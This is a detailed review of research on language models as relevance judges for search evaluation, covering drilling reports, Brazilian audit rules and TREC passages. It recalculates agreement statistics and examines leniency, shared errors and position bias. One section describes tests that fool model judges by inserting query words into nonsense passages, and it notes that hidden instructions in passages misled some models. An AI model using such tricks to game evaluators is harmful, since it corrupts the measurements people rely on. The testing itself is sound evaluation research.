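Written in terms of disagreement, kappa is

kappa = 1 − (p + q − 2 × recall × p) / (p + q − 2pq)

With a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.730, q is 0.842p. After dividing the top and bottom by p, the equation becomes

0.695 = 1 − 0.382 / (1.842 − 1.684p)

and p comes out at 0.35. The first expert therefore found about 35 per cent of the pairs relevant. With that figure, the precision and recall of each judge are enough to calculate everything else about it.

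| | Share accepted | Specificity | Kappa, calculated | Kappa, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 29% | 0.94 | (used to find p) | 0.695 |
| GPT-4o, generic prompt | 78% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4o, domain prompt | 63% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic prompt | 62% | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o mini, domain prompt | 85% | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.157 |
| Trained classifier | 35% | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.785 |

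The calculated and published kappas agree to within 0.003 for the classifier and two of the four model settings. The other two settings agree just as closely if their published kappas are exchanged, so two labels were almost certainly swapped in either the paper's heatmap of kappas or its table of precision and recall. The calculation doesn't identify which one is wrong, but in either case the paper's introduction wrongly pairs the best model's F1 of 0.671 with a kappa of 0.332. The correct kappa for that F1 is about 0.40, which is higher than the paper reports for its best model but still far below the 0.695 between the experts.

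At the recovered prevalence, accepting every report would give a precision of 0.35, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.52. GPT-4o with the generic prompt scores an F1 of 0.57 and GPT-4o mini with the domain prompt 0.575, so two of the four settings barely improve on accepting everything. Rejecting every report would give an accuracy of 65 per cent, which only GPT-4o with the domain prompt exceeds, at 68 per cent.

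Correia and colleagues suggest that the models could still be useful for a first pass, with experts checking the pairs the models accept. Based on the recovered counts, GPT-4o with the domain prompt would pass on about 630 of 1,000 pairs and miss 21 of the 350 relevant reports. That would save the experts a modest amount of work with a tolerable loss of relevant reports. GPT-4o mini with the same prompt would miss only 6 relevant reports, but the experts would still have to read about 845 pairs.

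### Why the models accept so much

According to Correia and colleagues, the models apply a broad definition of relevance and rely on keywords, probably because they were trained on general web text, whereas the experts consider whether a report would be useful. This explanation is plausible, but the paper has no breakdown of the models' false positives to test it. The study's design may account for some of those false positives.

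The merging of grades is one possible explanation for the low precision. The generic prompt reserves grade 1 for documents that do not match the query but contain "associated information", which roughly describes a topical near miss. The team probably merged the models' grades at the same point as the experts'. If so, a model that followed the prompt would have had its near misses counted as relevant. The experts had a marginal grade too, so these false positives are reports that the first expert judged not even marginally relevant. A stricter cutoff for the models alone might still have raised their precision considerably, but the paper gives results for only one cutoff.

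The domain prompt may also have encouraged the models to accept reports because they shared vocabulary with the query. Petrobras's confidentiality rules kept the full prompt out of the paper, but the published summary includes an instruction that strong overlap between the concepts in the query and the report indicates higher relevance. For the query "BOP pressure test procedure", the worked example gives the top grade to a report that a crew pressure-tested the blowout preventer, the set of valves that can seal a well, at 5,000 psi and that the result was OK. That report would satisfy an engineer who wanted records of past tests, but it would be almost no help to one who wanted to know how to carry out the test.

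The domain prompt had opposite effects on the two models. With it, GPT-4o accepted 63 per cent of pairs instead of 78, while GPT-4o mini accepted 85 per cent instead of 62. The directions stay the same even if the swapped labels are in the table of precision and recall. The smaller model may have applied the rule about overlap more mechanically, though the study did not test this. A prompt that improves one judge can make another from the same company much worse, so a new model needs its own validation even when the prompt stays the same.

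### The ranking of five search systems

Correia and colleagues then used each set of labels to score five search systems. BM25 is a long-established method that matches words. The other four, BGE, mContriever, ColBERT and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, compare numerical representations of the texts. The table gives the average share of the first ten results that are relevant according to each set of labels.

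| Search system | First expert | Second expert | Classifier | GPT-4o, domain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.689 | 0.726 | 0.694 | 0.957 |
| mContriever | 0.566 | 0.496 | 0.543 | 0.785 |
| BGE | 0.543 | 0.521 | 0.551 | 0.672 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.426 | 0.396 | 0.409 | 0.715 |
| ColBERT | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.413 | 0.502 |

The paper reports that both experts and the classifier ranked the systems in one stable order, with OpenAI's system last, and that the GPT labels raised OpenAI's system to second or third. This is true of recall (the share of all relevant reports that appear in the first ten results), where OpenAI's system is last by both experts' labels and third by all four sets of model labels, and three of the ten pairs of systems change order.

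The case is much weaker when judged by the precision figures in the table. The first expert ranks ColBERT last, not OpenAI's system. The two experts disagree about the order of two pairs of systems, while GPT-4o disagrees with the first expert about only one. The other three model settings produce the same order as GPT-4o on these figures.

Correia and colleagues attribute the rise of OpenAI's system to a judge favouring a search system built on similar technology. OpenAI's system gains the most from GPT-4o's labels (0.29), but BM25, which shares no technology with GPT-4o, gains 0.27. Leniency towards reports that share the query's words would explain BM25's gain, and perhaps part of the gain for OpenAI's system. Correia and colleagues acknowledge that five systems are too few to determine the cause.

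### How good the classifier is

Correia and colleagues present the classifier's F1 of 0.860 as better than that of a second human annotator. This comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on the first expert's labels and then scored on how well it reproduces them, while the second expert had no such training. It is fairer to test the classifier against the second expert's labels, which it never saw. Its kappa with that expert is 0.669, slightly below the 0.695 between the two experts. Converting this kappa to F1 as before gives about 0.77, against 0.793 between the experts. The classifier closely imitates the first expert, and the second expert agrees with it nearly as well as with the first. That is still a very good result, and none of the model settings had a kappa above 0.40 with either expert.

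The larger problem is that the classifier does worse on new queries. In the main test, the team split the labelled pairs at random, so the classifier had already seen labels for other reports on the same query. When they held out whole queries instead, the best F1 fell to 0.674. The paper describes this as still outperforming the best language model, but the margin is 0.003. Most of the classifier's advantage therefore comes from having expert labels for the same query, and an engineer who types a new query gets about the same quality from either method.

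In a larger check, the team ran the classifier on the top 1,000 BM25 results for every query. For a few queries, it accepted nearly everything, even at the lowest ranks. An expert then re-judged 111 reports from five queries, three of them chosen for their many acceptances. The classifier had judged 80 per cent of these reports correctly. All 22 errors were among the low-ranked reports it had accepted, and it was correct on only 69 per cent of that group. The troublesome queries were often broad or described routine procedures, and the classifier could not distinguish useful reports from those that merely mentioned the keywords. Training on an expert's labels had made it accept fewer near misses but had not eliminated the problem.

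The team preferred the classifier partly because of cost. They estimated that a single labelling pass over 108,292 reports for the 47 queries would cost about $23,800 with GPT-4o and $1,400 with GPT-4o mini. After the initial expense of paying the experts, the classifier costs almost nothing to run on ordinary hardware.

### Later judges trained on expert labels

Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, accept that a classifier may not transfer to new queries, so they train a separate one for every TREC topic, on the labels of the single assessor who judged it. Each starts from monoT5, a model already trained to rank passages, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights. They deliberately overfit the classifier to that assessor's idea of relevance. It is meant to label further passages for the same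 topic, such as those that a new search system finds after the assessors have finished, and Gienapp and colleagues rule out using it on any other topic.

With 64 to 256 labels per topic from the 2020 Deep Learning track, these classifiers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 to 0.88 with the assessors. Five prompted language models, including GPT-4o, reached 0.32 to 0.58 and marked far more passages as relevant than the assessors did. Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt helped some models slightly but lowered Ministral-3's alpha from 0.49 to 0.32 with one prompt. The classifiers also tend to mark too much text as relevant when it differs from monoT5's training data. Their precision was only 0.70 to 0.75 on Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles, whereas monoT5 was trained on web passages.

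The alphas above 0.8 should be discounted somewhat. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the released predictions and found that the share of relevant passages in the evaluation set ranges from 0 to 100 per cent across topics. A classifier can therefore score well by learning which topics have many relevant passages, even if it isn't especially good at telling passages apart within a topic. On the 28 topics with more than 50 relevant passages, the 64-label classifier's alpha was 0.68. The analysis also counts every passage graded 1 or higher as relevant, including on-topic passages without an answer, so the high alphas are not evidence that the classifiers can reject such passages.

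Agichtein and colleagues propose judging relevance with programs written by a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. For each topic, the model reads the official grade definitions and writes a short Python program that labels passages by searching for words, phrases, dates and numbers. The program checks whether a passage is on the subject, contains some answer, contains an exact answer, and is mainly about the query. A fixed formula converts the results into a grade, with a 1 for a passage that is on the subject but has no answer. Three independently written programs grade every passage, and the method rounds their average down. For "when was the salvation army founded", a passage that mentioned the organisation but not its founding date received grades of 1, 0 and 1, giving a final grade of 0, which matched the assessor's.

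In an optional version, the program's author sees some of the assessor's labels for the topic. The table gives alphas from the 2020 track for the passages Gienapp and colleagues had used for evaluation, excluding those Agichtein and colleagues had used as examples.

| Judge | Labels per topic | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 256 | 0.88 |
| Topic classifier | 64 | 0.81 |
| Programs | 16 | 0.67 |
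| Programs | 4 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompted | 0 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with UMBRELA | 0 | 0.53 |
| Programs | 0 | 0.49 |

Four labels, one for each grade, are enough to take the programs from performing worse than the prompted models to performing better. Given the same 16 labels, the programs agreed with the assessors more than the topic classifiers did on all seven TREC collections tested, although the difference was not statistically significant on two. Agichtein and colleagues had to retune the classifier for this comparison because its released settings classified almost every passage as relevant.

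A filter built on a classifier trained on few labels would let through useless text, whereas one built on the programs would lose good answers. On passages from the 2022 track, the classifier with 16 labels gave a grade of 2 or 3 to 25 per cent of the passages that the assessors had graded 0, including one about a dog trainer named London for a query about the politician London Breed. The programs made this error on about 6 per cent. Without labels, however, they rejected 11 per cent of the passages that the assessors had graded 2 or 3, giving them a grade of 0. Every program rejected a passage that explained cold bridging, the escape of heat through gaps in insulation, without using that phrase or either of its two common variants.

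Which passages the assessor labels matters more than how many. The gains in the table depend on having examples from every grade, and nobody can pick those without already knowing the grades. When the assessor instead labelled the top three BM25 results, which would be easy in practice, alpha changed by at most 0.03. In another test, the programs' author received 64 labels per topic, but on average fewer than five of them marked relevant passages. Agreement was lower than for programs written without labels.

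The programs' advantage over a prompted model is also smaller at the boundary that matters for question answering, between grades 1 and 2. On the 2021 track, the programs with 16 labels had a kappa of 0.588 at this boundary, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 0.506 without labels and 0.584 with the same 16 in its prompt. The labels seem to account for most of the improvement here, with little difference between using them in a program and in a prompt.

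Other developers train judges without expert labels. *Fine-tuning Small Language Models as Efficient Enterprise Search Relevance Labelers* (2026) describes training Phi-3.5 Mini, a small language model, on synthetic company search queries. Training on 14,000 examples raised its pairwise accuracy against human judgements from 42 to 64 per cent, and it matched or slightly surpassed GPT-4o. Given the results of the drilling study, matching GPT-4o is only weak evidence that a judge will be reliable in a specialist field.

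GPT-4o is an old model, and OpenAI has scheduled both it and GPT-4o mini for shutdown on 14 January 2027, so the drilling figures do not show how a current model would perform on the same reports. Correia and colleagues also did not try labelled examples in the prompt or step-by-step reasoning, either of which might have helped. On web passages, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did only slightly better than GPT-4o, with an alpha of 0.56 compared with 0.53. Drilling reports depend much more on specialist knowledge, so the gain there could be larger.

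## Brazilian audit rules: models that agree with each other more than with people

The drilling study tested two models from one company against two experts. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had four experts and three newer models from different companies grade the same documents, so readers can compare agreement among the models with agreement among the experts.

The documents come from a collection of 14,469 rules issued by Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, the TCU. Some govern its dealings with other public bodies, and others cover staff matters such as leave, remote work and overnight use of the garage. The 46 queries are based on frequent searches in the court's system. For each query, the team took documents that three versions of a search system had all placed in their top 50, then added others by hand to bring the total to 20. Removing private documents left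 812 query-document pairs. Since a search system had picked most of them, many of the irrelevant documents probably share the query's words or subject.

The annotators were four auditors from different units of the court who had helped to curate the collection. They graded a document 2 if it directly answered the query, 1 if it mentioned the topic or a related subject but was not sufficient, and 0 if it was on another subject. Grade 1 therefore includes both partial answers and documents that are on or near the topic but don't answer the query. The annotators received their guidelines orally and had to guess what each searcher wanted. For the query "rules of procedure", for example, an annotator could reasonably accept only the court's own rules, or also those of its training institute and the later acts that amend both sets. All the annotators who judged a query-document pair gave it the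 same grade in 54 per cent of cases, usually 0. In 18 per cent, one annotator gave a 0 and another a 2.

The team averaged the annotators' grades to get the reference labels and rounded the result, with halves going to the nearest even number. If one annotator gave a document a 2 and the other three gave it a 0, the average of 0.5 rounds to 0 and the document counts as irrelevant.

The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, which specialises in Brazilian Portuguese. Each graded every pair twice, using one prompt for a grade alone and another for a short rationale followed by a grade. Both prompts used the annotators' definitions and warned against giving a 2 to a document that only mentions similar terms. The models received the text of each document, whereas the annotators saw its title and summary and could open the full text.

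### Agreement within and between the two groups

Fernandes and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a two-grade difference four times as heavily as a one-grade difference.

| Raters compared | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Two model judges | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| A model judge and a person | 0.32 to 0.53 |

The range for models includes comparisons of each model's judgements under the two prompts, which gave 0.82 to 0.91. The lowest value, 0.63, comes from two different models and is still higher than any value between a model and a person.

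This consistency is not necessarily a sign of quality, because two judges also agree when they make the same mistake. In an invented example, an expert finds 20 of 100 passages relevant. Two model judges each accept all 20, plus 20 topical near misses. Each judge has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and a plain kappa of 0.55 with the expert. Only the overlap between the two judges' false positives varies.

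| False positives in common | Kappa between the judges | Passages both accept | Share of these that are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 1.00 | 40 | 50% |
| 5, as expected by chance | 0.38 | 25 | 80% |
| None | 0.17 | 20 | 100% |

When the judges accept the same near misses, they agree perfectly and the second judge adds no information. Agreement is lowest when their false positives are all different, but every passage that both accept is then relevant. Judges can therefore agree closely and still have poor precision, which can only be detected with the expert's labels.

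A rough calculation suggests that accuracy alone doesn't explain how much the models in the Brazilian study agree with each other. If two judges agreed only because both tracked the truth, their correlation would be about the product of their correlations with the truth. Treating the best kappa between a model and a person as a correlation gives 0.53 × 0.53, or 0.28. This estimate is too low because a single annotator's labels are an imperfect record of the truth. Dividing by the typical agreement between two people, about 0.64, raises it to 0.44. The lowest kappa between two models is well above 0.44.

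The models' similarities are not necessarily a flaw. The models all read the text without the title and summary, which may have led them to similar conclusions that the annotators did not reach. They may also apply the definition of grade 1 more literally than the annotators did. Grade 1 accounts for 23 to 42 per cent of the labels in each of the six model sets, compared with 15 per cent of the annotators' judgements.

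### Shared errors in other studies

Other studies have measured shared errors directly, though in tasks other than retrieval. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had model judges choose the better of two responses and recorded which choices were wrong. They convert the average correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

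equivalent number = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average error correlation)

Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much more accurate models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4. Choosing models from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that the errors of more accurate models tend to be more similar.

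Some of this overlap may come from the items rather than the models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that errors also cluster when some items are harder than others. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how the small models performed. The correlation among the strongest models barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This adjustment only partly addresses the problem, because an item can be hard for strong models for reasons that do not affect weak ones.

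### Leniency and its effect on kappa

Fernandes and colleagues subtracted the annotators' average grade from each model's grade. The mean of these differences is the model's bias, and the mean of their absolute values is its absolute error. The last column of the table covers the 360 pairs that received a 0 from every annotator who judged them.

| Judge | Pairs graded 1 or 2 (reference: 299) | Bias | Absolute error | Unanimously irrelevant pairs accepted |
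|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grade only | 392 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rationale | 415 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, grade only | 597 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini, rationale | 596 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 47% |
| Sabiazinho-4, grade only | 522 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 38% |
| Sabiazinho-4, rationale | 603 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 52% |

Every judge was more lenient than the annotators on average. The acceptances in the last column are the clearest evidence, since disagreement among the annotators cannot explain them. Specialising in Portuguese did not make Sabiazinho-4 stricter. Asking for a rationale made almost no difference to the absolute error and increased the bias of two of the three models.

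The link that Fernandes and colleagues report between smaller bias and higher kappa holds only roughly. DeepSeek with a rationale had the highest kappa with a person, 0.53, although DeepSeek was less biased without one. Sabiazinho-4 without a rationale had the lowest, 0.32, although it was more biased with one.

The formula for quadratic weighted kappa shows how much leniency can explain:

kappa = 2 × covariance / (sum of the two variances + squared difference between the two means)

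GPT-5 mini without a rationale gave an average grade of 1.06, compared with 0.56 in the reference labels. Subtracting this difference from all its grades would raise its kappa by only about a fifth, because the squared difference (0.25) is small relative to the sum of the two variances (1.21). DeepSeek without a rationale had almost no average bias, yet its kappa with every annotator was below the lowest kappa between any two people. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about which documents deserve a high grade.

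### Jev on four Portuguese collections

*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, October 2026) tested a different kind of model judge on the same 812 pairs and on three other collections. Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, chooses among fixed answers and returns probabilities but writes no text. The table adds plain kappas, calculated from the published counts.

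| Collection | Source of the reference labels | Grades | Weighted kappa | Plain kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormasTCU (audit rules) | Up to four experts per pair | 3 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Ulysses-RFCorpus (bills in Congress) | One expert per pair | 3 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Quati (web passages) | Language model | 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| JurisTCU (audit rulings) | Language model, reviewed by an expert | 4 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

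These comparisons cannot settle whether Jev shares errors with the models that made some of the labels. Its weighted kappa is higher against labels made by models than against labels made by people, which would be consistent with shared errors, but its plain kappa is lower on Quati than on Ulysses-RFCorpus. The collections also differ in their documents and number of grades. The JurisTCU figure needs particular caution because, although the expert who reviewed its labels agreed with them fully, the collection's creators warned that people tend to confirm a label they have already seen.

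On the audit rules, the errors resemble those in the drilling study. With grades 1 and 2 merged, Jev has a judge precision of 0.54 and a judge recall of 0.89. It gave a grade of 1 or 2 to 231 of the 513 documents with a reference grade of 0, but only 34 of them received a 2.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether Jev's different design leads to different errors. They had Jev and three language models grade essays, dialogues and answers against written criteria. From each of seven sets of graded items, they took Jev's 12 most confident errors, 84 in all. The language models gave the same wrong grade in 96 per cent of their verdicts on these items, against about 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent. Human disagreement may account for part of this, since most of the confident errors on items with several raters were on ones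 where the raters disagreed. Still, the result gives little reason to expect Jev to catch another model's false positives.

### Rankings by four measures

Fernandes and colleagues also used each set of labels to rank 15 search systems. The table shows Kendall's tau between each ranking and the one from the reference labels. P@10 and R@10 are precision and recall over the first ten results, as in the drilling study. MRR, or mean reciprocal rank, depends only on the position of the first relevant result. These three measures treat relevance as yes or no, with grades 1 and 2 both counting as yes, while nDCG uses the grades.

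| Labels | P@10 | R@10 | nDCG@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grade only | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rationale | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini, grade only | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini, rationale | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Sabiazinho-4, grade only | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Sabiazinho-4, rationale | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
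| Annotator 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Annotator 4 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

The study follows the convention of treating rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 as equivalent. Most sets of model labels meet this threshold for nDCG@10 and MRR, but none do for P@10 or R@10. Including a rationale raised the tau for nDCG@10 from 0.81 to 0.92 for DeepSeek and from 0.87 to 0.92 for Sabiazinho-4, but lowered it slightly for GPT-5 mini.

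Fernandes and colleagues note that the models sometimes reproduce the reference ranking better than a single annotator does. Missing labels probably explain much of this. Annotators 2 and 4 left 99 and 87 pairs unjudged, while the other two left only 7 each. No model beat either of the two more complete annotators on nDCG@10 or R@10.

A yes/no measure with a rank cutoff, such as P@10, could be more exposed to lenient labels because it gives a near miss labelled relevant full credit anywhere above the cutoff. Suppose system A returns grade 2 documents in its first three places and nothing else relevant. System B returns grade 2 documents in its first two places and near misses, which the expert grades 0, in ninth and tenth. P@10 is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. If a model judge raises the near misses to 1, B's P@10 becomes 0.4 and the order reverses. nDCG gives later positions less weight. Its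 total before normalisation is 4.26 for A and rises from 3.26 to only 3.85 for B, so A stays ahead. But if the judge gave the near misses a 2, B's total would be 4.44 and nDCG would reverse the order too.

False positives cause a further problem for R@10 because they increase the number of documents a system is supposed to find. The reference labels contain about 6.5 relevant documents per query, while GPT-5 mini accepted about 13. For a typical query, ten results that were all relevant by GPT-5 mini's labels would therefore have a recall of only 0.77.

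Leniency is probably not the whole explanation. DeepSeek was by far the least lenient model, but its labels ranked the systems by P@10 no better than Sabiazinho-4's did with a rationale. The systems were also very close on this measure. Across all 46 queries, the best system had 88 relevant documents in its 460 top-ten places and the worst had 63, so a few changed labels could reorder several systems. Close scores were more likely because eight of the 15 systems were variants of BM25, the word-matching method.

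The evidence that P@10 and R@10 fail comes only from this Portuguese collection. Fernandes and Pereira report that Jev's labels gave taus of 0.90 to 0.93 on the audit rules and the bills, but they tested only nDCG@10 and MRR. They also cite *Can we trust LLMs as relevance judges?* (Bencke, Paula and colleagues, 2024), which compared GPT-4o and the Portuguese model Sabiá-2 Medium with human labels on news articles and translated web passages. Labels from both models ranked four search methods in the same order as the human labels did, but the study used only nDCG@30, and ranking four methods is a very easy test.

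The order held even though Sabiá-2 Medium accepted 36 per cent of the irrelevant news articles in the sample, compared with 11 per cent for GPT-4o. It also gave top grades to some web passages that confirmed that a dog's teeth reveal its age but didn't explain how to tell. These passages are on topic, but they don't fully meet the needs of someone who searched for "dog age by teeth" to find out how old a dog is.

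English data offer some support for the difference between measures. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared rankings from GPT-4's labels with rankings from human labels for five years of the TREC Deep Learning track. Tau was 0.80 to 0.90 for nDCG and 0.62 to 0.85 for average precision, which also treats relevance as yes or no. It was higher for nDCG in every year. However, GPT-4 and the assessors had labelled different queries, so some of the disagreement may come from the queries rather than the labels.

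## Controlled tests: passages that share the question's words or topic but do not answer it

The drilling reports and audit rules show that model judges accept many documents that experts reject, but not why. A real document that contains a query's words is usually also about the query's subject and may contain part of an answer. To separate these causes, researchers take text that does not answer the query, change one thing, and check whether the model judge gives it a higher label.

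### Query words in irrelevant text

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests of this kind. Nine language models from four companies first labelled 4,222 passages that NIST assessors had graded for the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks. For most of the larger models, agreement with the assessors, measured by kappa, was within the range that earlier studies had found between people. The table covers the five strongest models with the shortest of three prompts, which gave only the grade definitions. The recall figures were calculated from the published shares.

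| Judge | Passages accepted (assessors: 33%) | Judge precision | Judge recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Command R+ | 84% | 0.39 | 0.99 |

Four of the five models accepted far more passages than the assessors did. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted about the same share as the assessors, but it was wrong about nearly a third of the passages it accepted.

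Alaofi and colleagues conclude that a model's "not relevant" labels are more reliable than its "relevant" labels. This holds for all five models, whose rejections were correct 84 to 98 per cent of the time, but part of the difference arises because the assessors rejected two-thirds of the passages. Random rejections would therefore be correct 67 per cent of the time, and random acceptances only 33 per cent.

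The passages that GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81 per cent of the query's words on average, compared with 71 per cent for those it correctly rejected. All nine models showed a gap in this direction. The wrongly accepted passages might have contained more of the query's words only because they were closer to the subject, so Alaofi and colleagues built meaningless passages that contained those words. For each of the 53 queries from 2021, they drew 100 random words from a collection of American English texts and either inserted the whole query at a random place or scattered its words through the passage.

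With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26 per cent of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query, or roughly 14 of the 53. It made fewer such errors with the two longer prompts, and fewer when the query's words were scattered through the passage.

Alaofi and colleagues also inserted queries into real passages that both the model and the assessors had rejected. This raised more of GPT-4's labels, but mostly only to grade 1. They count that as an error because the label should have stayed at 0, though a filter that accepts only grades 2 and 3 would still have blocked most of these passages. GPT-4o did well on both tests, especially the one with nonsense text. Instructions hidden in a passage could also mislead some of the models.

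Models and prompts that agreed better with the assessors usually made smaller errors in these tests (the correlation between kappa and error size was −0.68). The shortest prompt was an exception. It did well on kappa, so validation on ordinary passages alone would have favoured it, but it was clearly more vulnerable to inserted query words.

### Over-rating by four small models

A judge over-rates a passage when it gives a higher label than the expert did. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, using four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and variants of the UMBRELA prompt on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. When the models had to answer yes or no, they over-rated 19 to 45 per cent of all question-passage pairs and under-rated 2 to 11 per cent. Yu and colleagues describe this as a bias shared by all four models.

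The two ranges are not directly comparable, because a judge can over-rate only the passages that the assessors rejected, and those are the large majority. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of passages were relevant in 2019 and 15 per cent in 2020. With these shares, one can calculate how often each model misjudged relevant passages and how often it misjudged rejected ones. The kappas calculated from these error rates match the published ones to within 0.01.

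| Judge and year | Over-rated, of all pairs | Under-rated, of all pairs | Irrelevant passages accepted | Relevant passages rejected | Judge precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 2019 | 38% | 4% | 52% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 2019 | 19% | 11% | 26% | 41% | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B, 2019 | 22% | 7% | 29% | 28% | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 8B, 2019 | 21% | 6% | 28% | 23% | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 2020 | 45% | 2% | 53% | 11% | 0.23 |
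| Llama 3.2 3B, 2020 | 19% | 6% | 22% | 41% | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B, 2020 | 22% | 4% | 26% | 29% | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 8B, 2020 | 23% | 3% | 28% | 19% | 0.34 |

Only Gemma is strongly lenient. Mistral is wrong about equally often on relevant and irrelevant passages, and Llama is more likely to reject a relevant passage than to accept an irrelevant one. Frequent mistakes on a collection of mostly irrelevant passages are enough to explain why these two models over-rate. Whichever model is used as a filter, at least half of the passages it accepts are useless.

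On the four-grade scale, the models over-rated 45 to 67 per cent of pairs. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade, but often gave it a 1 or a 2. Over-rating was less common with yes/no labels, and Yu and colleagues suggest that models may be better suited to them, but a scale with more grades also offers more ways to be slightly too high. When the team merged the four grades into yes and no, they found less over-rating than when they had asked for yes or no directly. Someone who needs yes/no labels may therefore do better to ask for four grades and merge them.

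### Confidence as a guide to error

A developer who cannot check every label might send an expert only the ones the model is least confident about. This works if a model is less confident when it is wrong. Yu and colleagues averaged the probability that each model assigned to its chosen label, separately for correct and incorrect labels.

Average confidence was almost the same for true and false positives. On the four-grade scale, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 for true positives and from 0.87 to 0.99 for false positives. The largest gap for any model was 0.04, and on the 2019 data Gemma's average was very slightly higher for false positives. With yes/no labels, every model averaged above 0.95 whether it was right or wrong.

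A model might average 0.98 confidence on both correct and incorrect labels and still give most of its lowest values to errors, so checking the least confident tenth of its labels would be worthwhile. Yu and colleagues do not report how well confidence ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, but their results suggest that a high probability on a single label is no reason to trust it.

### Comparing two passages

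Labels depend on how strict a judge is, but a judge that is lenient with every passage can still rank the better of two passages higher. Partly for this reason, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) compares different kinds of model judge by how they rank passages.

Yu and colleagues tested the same four models on pairs of passages. For each query, they sorted the passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable, and sampled 20 pairs from each combination of two groups. The model had to choose one passage and was given each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it chose differently the second time, the team counted a tie.

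| Outcome | Four models, both years | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Better passage chosen both times | 50 to 61% | 25% |
| Tie: choice changed with the order | 24 to 45% | 50% |
| Worse passage chosen both times | 4 to 10% | 25% |

Most failures were ties, and the models consistently preferred the worse passage in only a small share of pairs. With ties excluded, the models chose the better passage 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Nearly a third of pairs ended in a tie even when one passage was among the best and the other was unacceptable.

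If a model's choice changes when the passages are swapped, their position mattered more than their content. Yu and colleagues call this a tie and interpret it as the model treating both passages as equally relevant. The design does not quite show that, because the models had no option to call a tie, and a model could detect a small difference in quality and still be swayed by position. In about three-quarters of ties, the model's confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders.

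Judging each pair in both orders helps developers spot likely errors better than the model's confidence does. A choice that stays the same in both orders is usually right, and developers can send the remaining pairs to an expert. But each comparison then requires two calls, and with these models a quarter to nearly half of the pairs would remain undecided.

### Three sentences about goldfish

To find out what raises a label, Yu and colleagues took passages that both the assessors and the model had rejected and added one sentence at the start. They wrote three versions for each query, and the table shows those for "do goldfish grow", with the grade that the TREC definitions seem to require.

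| Inserted sentence | What it contains | Grade it deserves | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan", given suitable conditions | The answer, without the query's words | 2 | Mostly gave 1 or 2, and rarely 3 |
| A remark that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | The query's words, without an answer | 0 | Gemma raised its labels about as much as for the real answer; Qwen mostly stayed at 0 |
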